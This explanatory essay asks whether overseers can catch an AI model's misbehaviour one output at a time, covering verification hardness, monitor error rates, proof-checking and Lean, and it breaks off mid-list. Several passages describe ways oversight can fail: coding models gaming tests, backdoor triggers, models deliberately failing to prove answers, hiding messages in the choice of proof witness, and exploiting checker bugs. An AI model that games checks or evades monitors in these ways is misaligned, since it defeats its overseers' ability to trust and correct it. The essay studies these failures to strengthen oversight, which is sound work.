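# Can a model's misbehaviour on one input be caught without understanding the whole model?

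## The question, and the argument for answering yes

AI oversight means deciding whether to accept or stop what an AI model produces. The overseer may be a person, a computer program or a second, weaker model. The overseer looks for misbehaviour, meaning an output that it would judge wrong, harmful or deceptive if it knew all the facts. The most reassuring way to rule out misbehaviour would be to understand the model completely and conclude that no input can cause it, but nobody can do this for a large language model. A more modest plan is to judge each output as it arrives, without judging what the model would have done with a different input.

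### One network, two claims

A trained neural network is a function. Numbers go in (pixel values, sensor readings, words turned into numbers), numbers come out, and in between the network computes several layers of intermediate numbers. In the networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied, each layer follows the rule

V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i)

where V_i is the list of numbers in layer i, and W_i and B_i hold the weights and biases, which training has fixed. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The weights stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers V_i change with every input, and researchers call them activations.

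One of their examples is small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x, two hidden nodes that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output equal to max(0, x) − max(0, −x). For x = 3, the activations are 3 and 0 and the output is 3. For x = −2, they are 0 and 2 and the output is −2. Running the network once is enough to confirm either result. Confirming that the output equals the input for every x requires an argument that treats positive and negative numbers separately, because a different ReLU is active in each case.

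Let f be a network and Bad the set of input–output pairs that count as misbehaviour. A whole-model guarantee is the claim that (x, f(x)) lies outside Bad for every x, or for every x in some large class. A single-case claim is that (x*, f(x*)) lies outside Bad, where x* is an input somebody has supplied. The guarantee implies the single-case claim, but not the reverse. However, an overseer who can determine whether the single-case claim holds for each input supplied may not need the guarantee, because an input that nobody supplies does no harm.

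### Why the claim about every input is so much harder

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n patterns of on and off, and within any one pattern the network is linear. The ReLUs make the question hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that without them the question becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

Katz and colleagues proved that the difficulty is general. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network maps some input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities to an output that satisfies another. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every instance. One half of their proof illustrates the asymmetry between the two claims, because the proposed solution is an input, and checking it means running the network once and looking at the output.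 The other half translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about making many either-or clauses true together, into a network.

The problem is already hard for very thin networks. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved it NP-complete for ReLU networks four neurons wide whose only input is one number between 0 and 1. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also shows hardness at width four, for networks with four inputs. At width one the problem is easy. Bournez and colleagues also show that the version that matters most to an overseer, whether a network meets a specification on every input, is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but in general there is no known short proof that none exists.

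The gap is wider still for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text and classify it. Running one on a given text takes time polynomial in the size of the network and the length of the text. But for the idealised transformers common in theoretical work, whether a transformer accepts any text at all is undecidable, which means no program can answer the question correctly for all of them. Real hardware rounds numbers to a fixed number of bits, which makes the question decidable but still NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can answer it quickly in every case. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts anything, or whether two of them behave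 identically. This means that the memory required grows exponentially in the worst case.

Worst cases can mislead. Katz and colleagues found that once their solver had fixed about a tenth of the ReLUs as on or off, the rest were often determined. However, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) makes it harder to dismiss the hard instances as rare exceptions that a small random change to the parameters would make easy. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a set-up of this kind, in which clipped and rounded Gaussian noise shifts every weight and bias independently. All these results concern methods that must always give a correct answer. Methods that sometimes give no answer remain possible, and people use them.

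In practice, too, proving that a network has a property across a range of inputs can take far longer than running it on one input. Katz and colleagues tested prototype networks for a drone collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a fixed limit when an intruder is far away and much slower. Proving this for 41 networks took 394,517 seconds, more than four and a half days, and the solver ran out of time on four others. Running one of these networks on a single encounter takes about 13,000 multiplications, roughly one per parameter, which a computer finishes in well under a second.

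Tools have improved since. The 2026 edition of the field's annual competition allows six hours in total for 186 questions about the same networks. Yet Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, which makes it far smaller than a current language model. The organisers of the vision transformer benchmark cut its models down to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Many of the questions are also local. A typical one is whether the label of one image can change when every pixel moves by at most 1/255.

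Developers of large models therefore rely on tests when they cannot prove how a model will behave, and tests cover only a sample of possible inputs. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from a few months later. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and it paused access.

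Running a network once reveals its output, but it may still be hard to tell whether that output is misbehaviour. In the theorems this is easy, because Bad, which defines misbehaviour, is a few linear inequalities. But if the output is a computer program and misbehaviour means a security hole, then "this output is fine" is a claim about everything that could happen when the program runs, and it may be very hard to settle. The hardness results show that the claim about the whole model can be far harder to settle than the claim about one case, but they don't limit how hard one case can be.

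### Verifying and flagging

An overseer can either verify a model's outputs or flag them. Verifying means accepting an output only when a check has shown it to be good. Flagging means marking an output as suspect, without guaranteeing that unmarked outputs are good. When it's unclear whether an output is good, a verifying overseer blocks it, and so loses good work that nobody knew how to prove good. A flagging overseer lets it through, and so also accepts any bad output that resembles a good one closely enough.

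Computer scientists have a well-developed theory of verifying computations, in which an untrusted machine returns an answer together with a proof that is easy to check. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, require that checking the proof take much less work than the computation itself. They also point out that the proof shows that the machine ran the computation it was asked to run, but doesn't show whether that was a good computation to run. For example, a proof that a network produced a certain sentence would be no evidence that the sentence is true.

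AI companies today mostly flag possible misbehaviour by their models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a stack of monitors for internal use. The stack starts with readings of the model's activations, which take little compute, followed by a model that reviews the behaviour, an investigative agent, further automated investigation, and finally people.

### How much understanding is "without understanding"?

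A model can be understood to different degrees. Suppose a coding agent has just submitted a change to a program. An overseer who sees only the output can read the change and run the tests. With a little more access, the overseer can read one internal signal, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from the model's activations. A local explanation is more demanding, since it must account for why the model wrote this particular line, though it claims nothing about other lines or tasks. A broader explanation covers the model's behaviour on a distribution, say all routine changes to programs of this sort. The broadest covers everything the model does on any input, which is the literal meaning of "understanding the whole model".

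Judging one case sometimes requires explaining more than that case. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), the overseer first looks for an explanation of some regularity in the model's behaviour on a trusted set of examples, then checks whether the same explanation covers the new output. The overseer therefore has to explain behaviour on a distribution, which is still much less than explaining the whole model.

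### Four premises

The argument that an overseer can catch misbehaviour case by case, without understanding the whole model, needs four things to be true.

1. Stopping each bad output in time is enough to prevent the harm.
2. This input, this output and the computation between them settle whether the output is bad.
3. Settling it costs far less than understanding the whole model.
4. The check's error rate holds in the cases that matter, including for a model that developers have trained in ways that favour passing the check.

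If all four hold, the conclusion follows. They can fail separately, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

Premise 1 is partly about timing. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that in March 2026 OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed sessions after they had ended. Such a review can identify the agent responsible and supply examples for retraining, but it cannot restore a deleted database. Even a quick alarm may not be enough. ARC hopes that a flag lets the developer shut the system down and retrain it on the offending case, but acknowledges in the same note that this could be inadequate if a temporary shutdown would itself cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case properly even after looking at it.

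Premise 2 is that the single case contains all the evidence. This is clearly true of a false arithmetic answer, but less clearly true of a step that looks harmless and becomes harmful only in combination with twenty others. After the failures in its long-running model, OpenAI added monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of actions in a task. Counting the entire trajectory as "the output" would preserve the premise, but there would be much more to check, and the check could not finish until later.

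Premise 3 gets some support from the hardness results and more from an analogy with sabotage. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model behave differently when it receives a rare input, the trigger. ARC expects that recognising the attack with the triggering input in hand is "radically easier" than finding the backdoor without that input. ARC states this without proof, but it is plausible because an overseer who sees the attack already has the trigger and doesn't need to search for it.

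Premise 4 reintroduces a claim about many inputs. An error rate of one in a hundred describes how a check performs over a population of cases, and that population can change. The claim is about the check rather than the model, which is progress, because people can design a check to be simple. In some interactive proofs, the error bound holds whatever the untrusted party does. For a detector trained on examples, the error rate is a measurement, and it applies to new cases only to the extent that they resemble the old ones.

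### Error rates when misbehaviour is rare

A detector at a given setting has a recall, the share of misbehaving outputs it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of good outputs it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, uses the miss rate, which is one minus recall. It argues that both error rates should be low, because missed cases reduce safety and false alarms overwhelm the people who have to deal with them.

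If a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate checked a million outputs, ten of them bad, it would typically flag nine or ten of the bad outputs and about 10,000 good ones. A reviewer who picked an alarm at random would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of finding real misbehaviour, and reviewing every alarm at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Even a full review could miss some misbehaviour, because the detector has only about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of flagging all ten bad outputs, assuming its misses are independent.

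A detector's published precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine, can overstate how reliable those alarms would be where failures are rarer. Precision depends on how common the bad cases are, while recall and the false-positive rate do not. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on 165 runs of AI agents, 144 of which had failed, and found precision of about 0.97 to 0.99. The paper also calculates precision at more ordinary failure rates for its combined detector, which has 63% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. Precision drops to 0.25 if 5% of runs fail, and to 0.06 if 1% fail.

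A second detector can remove most false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it has the same error rates and checks every output the first one flags, the 10,000 false alarms fall to about 100, while recall falls from 95% to about 90%. Stacked monitors like OpenAI's rely on this effect. But independence is a strong assumption, because two detectors that learned from similar examples will tend to be wrong about the same outputs.

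Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random bad output above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is a poor guide to rare events. A detector that scores every bad output above exactly 95% of the good ones has an AUROC of 0.95, but it catches nothing when the threshold is set for a 1% false-positive rate, because the other 5% of good outputs score higher than every bad one. Another detector with the same AUROC could rank nine in ten bad outputs above every good one, and so catch at least 90% of bad outputs at the same false-positive rate.

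Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more informative, but it can still vary from one kind of case to the next. *hacktrace* (2026) measured how well detectors notice a coding model taking shortcuts to pass its tests. With one threshold for all tasks, set at 1% false positives, a detector called MultiMax caught 92% of the shortcuts overall, but only 71% on tasks where the model could edit the tests. An overseer who relied on the overall figure would expect to miss 8% of the shortcuts on those tasks, but would miss 29%. If a developer then trained the model against that detector, rewarding whatever raised no alarm, the training would reward the shortcuts the detector missed.

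## Checking an answer by demanding a proof

An overseer doesn't need to study a model if the model supplies an easily checked proof with each answer. This is the strongest case for premise 3, that judging one output takes far less work than understanding the model that produced it. Computer scientists first developed the idea for ordinary software, which can also be too complicated for its users to follow.

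### Programs that come with a check

In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed running a second program, a checker, every time a program returns an answer. The checker can run the program on further inputs, but it never reads the program's code. If the answer is wrong, the checker must report a bug with high probability, whatever the program does on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must approve the answer with high probability. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may give either verdict.

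One of their checkers deals with graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs G and H are isomorphic if relabelling the points of G can turn it into H. Suppose a program claims that G and H are not isomorphic. The checker randomly picks one of the two graphs, randomly shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to G. If the claim is true, a correct program answers yes exactly when the checker picked G. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from G or H, so the program's answer matches the pick only half the time. A false claim has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds, and the checker doesn't need any information about how the program works.

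A certifying algorithm saves the checker from having to ask further questions, because it returns a witness with every answer. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, set out the requirement. For an input x, an output y and a witness w, the checker tests a relation W(x, y, w), and somebody proves in advance that

if x is a valid input and W(x, y, w) holds, then y is a correct output for x.

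That proof covers every input, but it is about the problem and the witness, not the algorithm. The same checker therefore works for any source of answers, including a neural network. For example, to show that a graph is connected, meaning that a path joins every pair of points, a program can give as its witness a spanning tree, which is a branching set of lines that reaches every point. To show that the graph is not connected, it can give some of the points, with no line joining them to the rest.

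The checker can be much simpler than the algorithm. One of the harder algorithms in LEDA, a widely used software library, finds the largest set of lines in a graph such that no two share an endpoint. Describing the algorithm and its code takes 15 pages, while the checker fits on one. Alkassar and colleagues proved properties of the checkers but not of the algorithms. An algorithm might still fail on some inputs, but then the checker would reject its output.

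### Two divisions and a sum

Suppose a user asks an opaque model for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both. The model answers 53 and supplies two further numbers, 1 and −1. The user does three small calculations:

212 ÷ 53 = 4

159 ÷ 53 = 3

1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53

The two divisions leave no remainder, so 53 is a common divisor of 212 and 159. The sum shows that there is no larger one, because any number that divides both also divides their difference, which is 53.

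A model that answered 106 would fail, because 159 ÷ 106 leaves a remainder. The answer 1 passes both divisions, but the model would also need whole numbers s and t for which 212s + 159t = 1. Since 212 is 4 × 53 and 159 is 3 × 53, 212s + 159t is always a multiple of 53 and can never be 1. Every other false answer fails a division, because the only common divisors of 212 and 159 are 1 and 53.

A rejection is less informative than an acceptance. If the model had answered 53 but supplied 2 and −1, the sum would have come to 265 and the user would have rejected a correct answer. The user can also accept a witness other than the one they had in mind. The numbers 4 and −5 work as well, because 848 − 795 is also 53.

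This example shows that the user doesn't need to trust the model. Checking saves little work here, because the user could find the greatest common divisor of these numbers in two steps with Euclid's method of repeated division. Checking saves more work on harder problems.

### Interactive proofs

Some claims have no short witness, but a prover can still convince a verifier by answering its questions, as the program in the graph example does. In an interactive proof system, the prover is powerful and untrusted, while the verifier must run in polynomial time and can toss coins. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines the two guarantees for a problem where each input x has one correct output F(x).

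- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover that, for every x, gets the verifier to accept F(x) with probability 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover, every x and every wrong output y, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s.

The number s is the soundness error. It is zero for the greatest common divisor and one half for a single round of the graph test. "Every prover" includes one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code, so it includes a model trained to fool this verifier. But the prover must not learn the verifier's random choices in advance. In the graph test, a prover that could see the coin would pass every round.

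Repeating the test k times with fresh coin flips reduces the soundness error from s to s^k, because the verifier's random choices make the runs independent and the prover cannot undo this. Stacked monitors get the same benefit only if their mistakes happen to be independent.

A small s doesn't guarantee that most accepted answers are right, because s limits only the chance that a given false answer passes. Suppose a model is right once in a thousand attempts and s is 1%. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. As many as 999 of the wrong ones could pass, so about ten in eleven accepted answers might be false. Running the test three times on each answer reduces s to one in a million and the expected number of false acceptances to about 0.1.

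Adi Shamir's theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, states that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. A written strategy might have to cover exponentially many replies by the opponent, but a powerful enough prover could convince the verifier in a polynomial number of exchanges.

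The theorem even covers some whole-model guarantees. Deciding whether a ReLU network meets a specification on every input is coNP-complete, and PSPACE contains coNP, so the problem has an interactive proof. But no interactive proof system with a single prover can handle the questions about fixed-precision transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues showed to be EXPSPACE-complete.

Shamir's theorem places no limit on how long the honest prover takes, so a real model may be unable to produce a proof that exists in principle. Amit and colleagues point to more practical results for narrower classes of problem. In a doubly efficient proof system the honest prover also runs in polynomial time. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built such systems in 2008 for computations that split well into parallel steps, with a verifier that runs in nearly linear time.

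### Training a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues asked whether a trained neural network could act as the prover. Developers usually measure a model's accuracy as an average over many questions, so a user can't tell from a score of 90% whether a particular answer is correct. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove it correct to a fixed verifier, which people have written by hand and proved sound.

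Let V be the verifier, P the model and μ the distribution from which its inputs come. The model's verifiability is

ver(P) = Pr[V accepts y after questioning P],

where x comes from μ and y is the model's answer to x. A model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β. The correct answer F(x) appears nowhere in the formula, but a verifiable model must still be a fairly accurate one. V can accept in two ways, since y is either correct or wrong. The probability that y is correct and V accepts is at most the probability that y is correct. The probability that y is wrong and V accepts is at most s. Hence

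β ≤ Pr[V accepts] ≤ Pr[y is correct] + s,

and so the model is correct with probability at least β − s. A model that proves 96% of its answers to a verifier with a 1% soundness error must be right at least 95% of the time.

Verifiability is an average over μ, whereas soundness holds for every input. If users start asking unfamiliar questions, the model may prove fewer of its answers, but false answers are no more likely to be accepted. Premise 4 requires this guarantee, and a detector trained on examples cannot provide it. However, the overseer cannot control how often the model produces a proof. A model that fails to prove a true answer, whether through inability or on purpose, doesn't violate soundness.

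The paper gives two training methods. Transcript Learning uses records of exchanges that the verifier accepted, and trains the model to reproduce the prover's side one token (a small unit of text, here often a digit) at a time. This in effect raises the probability that the model matches the recorded proof exactly. That probability is a lower bound on verifiability, because a different valid proof would also pass, just as 4 and −5 would for 212 and 159. Developers can produce the records by running an honest prover, if a fast one exists. They can also choose a solution first and construct a problem to fit it, though the model may then learn quirks of the construction.

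Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no records. The model produces an answer and a proof, and the training program updates the model's parameters only if the verifier accepts the proof. Amit and colleagues proved that these updates point, on average, in the direction that increases verifiability. But a model that never produces an acceptable proof is never updated, so they suggest starting with Transcript Learning. They note that developers have since widely adopted a version of the method for large language models, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

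They also proved a convergence theorem for Transcript Learning. It gives a number of samples sufficient, in expectation, to reach verifiability 1 − ε. This number grows as C²/ε², where C is the number of tokens the prover sends, so doubling the length of the proofs or halving the permitted failure rate quadruples it. The theorem assumes a kind of convexity that deep networks generally lack, so it explains why short proofs help but doesn't guarantee that training a real model will succeed.

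They trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, to compute the greatest common divisor of pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested each model on 1,000 pairs that were not in its training data. The verifier sent no queries and only checked the two extra numbers, so its soundness error was zero.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
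| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain Transcript Learning, the model gave about 385 correct answers per thousand that it could not prove. An overseer who accepted only proved answers would have discarded all of them. Reinforcement learning recovered about half, but the paper's text describes a rise in proved answers from 40% to 79.3% that took four million training iterations, against 100,000 for the Transcript Learning runs. The best results came from training the model to write out the first few steps of Euclid's method before the proof. Models trained this way also proved answers for many pairs that need more steps than their training had spelled out, so they weren't just copying the procedure.

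The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce proofs with little loss of accuracy, though on a problem that computers solved long before neural networks existed. Each new kind of question would also need its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model.

### Mathematics that AI writes and Lean checks

Formal mathematics removes part of that limitation, because a single verifier can check proofs on almost any mathematical subject. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant from 2013, eases this bottleneck by using a small program called the kernel to check proofs that mathematicians have rewritten as code. Users can also export a proof and check it independently, as Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura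 explains in *Lean* (2026).

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, they came from an unreleased internal model. Mathematicians outside the company therefore couldn't run or inspect the model, but they didn't need to in order to check a result that came with a complete formal proof.

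Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena, so nobody had formally checked them. OpenAI had warned in the notes accompanying the release that some of the unformalised results could have problems.

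The three withdrawn papers all lacked Lean code, but they are weak evidence that formal checking helps, because all three were withdrawn over the same mistake. Even if checking made no difference, that mistake had a better than even chance of landing among the 55% of papers without Lean code. A better reason to trust the checked papers is that an argument that depends on a wrong sign contains a step that doesn't follow, and the kernel should reject it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August, each with a Lean certificate. The October release contained many more results, but not all of them came with Lean code.

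Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and when the mathematician behind Xena tried to compile it, the computer ran out of memory. Compiling it required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. It also required a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in principle delete the user's files. But nobody had to understand the model or read most of the proof to check it.

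### Whether Lean proved the right statement

Somebody still has to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that Xena counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it had, but a reader who saw only that the paper had a Lean proof could easily have assumed so.

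A statement can also be wrong in a detail. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but this does no harm because nobody can prove it. A slip that made the statement trivially true would be more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would be true because no such n exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

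An expert can check a two-line statement at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that fix what the theorem means. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list, and calls the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a classification, because a mistake in one definition would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false. The existence of a proof would not help catch a statement that is vacuously true.

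Formal proof therefore reduces the human work without eliminating it. Reading the 5,600 lines for Axiom's theorem is a lot of work, but they are about 2% of the code behind the statement, and the number of lines to read doesn't depend on the size of the model that wrote the proof. Xena saw no reason to expect OpenAI's formal statements to fail such checks, but noted that nobody had yet done them for many of the papers.

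### Mistakes in the checker

Soundness is proved for a verifier as designed, but the program that implements it may contain mistakes. When Alkassar and colleagues formally examined the one-page LEDA checker, they found that it never confirmed that the chosen lines belonged to the graph, so a faulty algorithm could have returned nonexistent lines and still passed.

Two bugs in Lean's kernel came to light in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July (Lean, 2026). It let malicious code get a false theorem accepted, but did not affect the procedure the developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. Three days after the fix, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple number sequence. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in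 *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it worked only because of the second bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving the formal bug report.

This second flaw defeated even the recommended procedure. An independent checker called nanoda didn't share it, but according to Lean's release notes, Kumar had demonstrated a way to exploit the kernel bug and a separate nanoda bug in the same proof. Two independently written checkers protect well against accidental errors, but less well against a prover that can study both and search for a weakness in each. Still, a kernel is small and stable, and each repair is permanent. Developers can test it, rewrite it and prove things about it in ways nobody can yet manage for a large language model.

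### When the specification leaves something out

Outside mathematics, it is often harder to say what the model should prove. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification says only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a model could prove that it does. The developer also needs to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Sorting is simple enough that programmers know both conditions, but for a program that handles medical records or runs a power station, a complete list of requirements may not exist.

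Training can make such gaps more harmful. Reinforcement learning from a verifier rewards any answer the verifier accepts, so a model that happens to return the empty list gets the same reward as one that learns to sort. The soundness theorem doesn't prevent this, because the empty list satisfies the specification.

A correct answer can also be harmful, even when the specification captures exactly what the user asked for. Some encryption keys are secure because it is hard to split a large number into its two prime factors. A thief who asks a model for the factors of somebody else's key can check the answer with one multiplication, and this proof makes the answer more useful for the theft.

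Valid proofs can also carry hidden information. For 212 and 159, the witness could be 1 and −1, 4 and −5, 7 and −9, or any of infinitely many other pairs. A model could pass a message to another program through its choice of pair. The overseer could close this particular channel by accepting only the smallest pair, but would first have to realise that the channel exists.

To block harmful answers by demanding proofs, an overseer would need a formal definition of harm, and nobody has one for most of the harms people worry about in AI. But people can recognise many harmful outputs when they see them, so some proof systems let the verifier consult human judgement instead of a formula.

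## Checking a random part of an answer

An overseer who cannot check a whole answer can still check parts of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces a conference schedule along with a claim that it has no conflicts. The claim breaks down into a list of requirements. Each session must fit the hours when its speakers and room are available, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. The organiser has the availability records and can check any one requirement by comparing a few start and end times. But the list might have 200 requirements, and the organiser might have time to check only some of them.

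### How many checks are enough

Say the organiser picks a requirement at random, checks it, and repeats, sometimes drawing the same one twice. If k requirements are violated, one check misses them all with probability 1 − k/200, and n checks miss them all with probability

(1 − k/200)^n.

If only one requirement is violated, a 95% chance of finding it takes 598 random checks. That is about three times the work of reading the whole list, which would find the violation for certain. Never checking the same requirement twice reduces the number to 190, which is still almost the whole list. If 20 requirements are violated, 29 checks are enough for the same chance of finding at least one, or 27 without repeats.

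The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of requirements violated and very little on the length of the list. If that fraction is ε, the organiser needs roughly 3/ε checks. When a tenth of the requirements are violated, 29 checks suffice whether the list has 200 requirements or two million. Spot checks therefore work well against a model that scatters careless mistakes through its answer, but badly against one that makes a single deliberate mistake.

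Spot checks can also be good enough when a single mistake does little harm. If the organiser can move one clashing session on the day, a schedule with one or two conflicts is acceptable, and 29 passed checks are decent evidence that there aren't twenty conflicts. So spot checks suit answers whose errors would be widespread, and answers that don't depend on any single step.

### Human judgement as an oracle

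Checking a schedule requires only records and a clock, but many answers contain parts that somebody has to judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of training a model to write legal contracts. Every training example needs a verdict on a contract, and having a lawyer read each one in full would cost too much.

Theorists represent the lawyer as an oracle, which the prover and verifier can question but whose workings they cannot inspect. Judging a contract then becomes a computation that asks the oracle questions and combines the answers by a fixed rule. The goal is for the verifier to confirm the result with far fewer questions than the full computation requires.

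The classical theory of interactive proofs doesn't cover this case. The standard proof that IP = PSPACE rewrites a computation as a polynomial, so that the verifier can test the prover's claims at random points, including points that correspond to no real input. This requires a formula for every step of the computation, and no such formula is known for steps like a lawyer's judgement.

A result relativizes if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) cites a 1994 proof that the two classes differ, with probability 1, when the oracle's answers are random. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers a result on interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. Debate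 between two models relativizes, but it requires a second model as able as the first, so Chen and colleagues looked for a method that needs only one.

### Why no method works for every oracle

Barbara and colleagues proved that no such method can be fully general. For any running time t, there are t-step computations that query a random oracle and that no verifier can check if its own number of queries grows more slowly than t. Allowing many rounds of interaction with the prover doesn't help, and neither does assuming that the prover has limited computing power.

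The argument builds on older work that compares two oracles differing in a few randomly chosen places. A verifier that makes few queries will almost certainly miss those places, so it gets the same answers from both oracles. Barbara and colleagues then construct a problem whose correct answer depends on what the oracle returns in those places.

As a simpler case, suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and the question is whether the number of faulty ones is even. Changing the judgement on any one passage reverses the answer, so a prover can make the answer wrong by misreporting a single judgement. A verifier that asks the lawyer about 100 randomly chosen passages has only a 10% chance of catching the misreport.

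The theorem applies to random oracles, whose answers follow no pattern. Because a lawyer's judgements follow many patterns, the theorem leaves open whether human judgements can be checked with little work. But any method for doing so must assume something about either the judgements or how the computation uses them. Chen and colleagues found two methods, one using each kind of assumption.

### Robust computations

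The first assumption is that the computation is ε-robust. This means that if it asks the oracle ℓ questions, its output stays the same on every input when anyone changes at most εℓ of the answers. Changing one answer can alter later questions that depend on it. Those questions are then recomputed, and only the answers that someone changed directly count towards the limit.

Suppose the prover claims that a robust computation ends in "accept". The method has five steps.

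1. The prover runs the computation and records the list Q of all the questions and the oracle's answers. Whether a given list leads to "accept" is an ordinary mathematical question, because working it out requires no further questions to the oracle.

2. The two parties run a proof of proximity, an interactive proof in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. The verifier may fail to reject a bad list that is close to a good one, but it will probably reject any list that differs from every good list in at least a fraction ε of its entries. Robustness makes this enough. If the correct output is "reject", every list within ε of the true Q also leads to "reject". The true Q is then far from every list that leads to "accept", and the verifier will probably reject it.

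3. The verifier has no copy of Q, so it asks the prover for the entries it needs and puts those questions to the oracle to confirm the answers. It must also confirm that they are the questions the computation would really ask. If the questions depend only on the original input, an ordinary interactive proof can establish this.

4. If some questions depend on earlier answers, the verifier works backwards one level at a time, with another proof of proximity at each level. This would give a dishonest prover some freedom, because each proof shows only that the entries fit some list close to the right one. There are many such lists, and the prover could choose among them after learning which entries the verifier wants.

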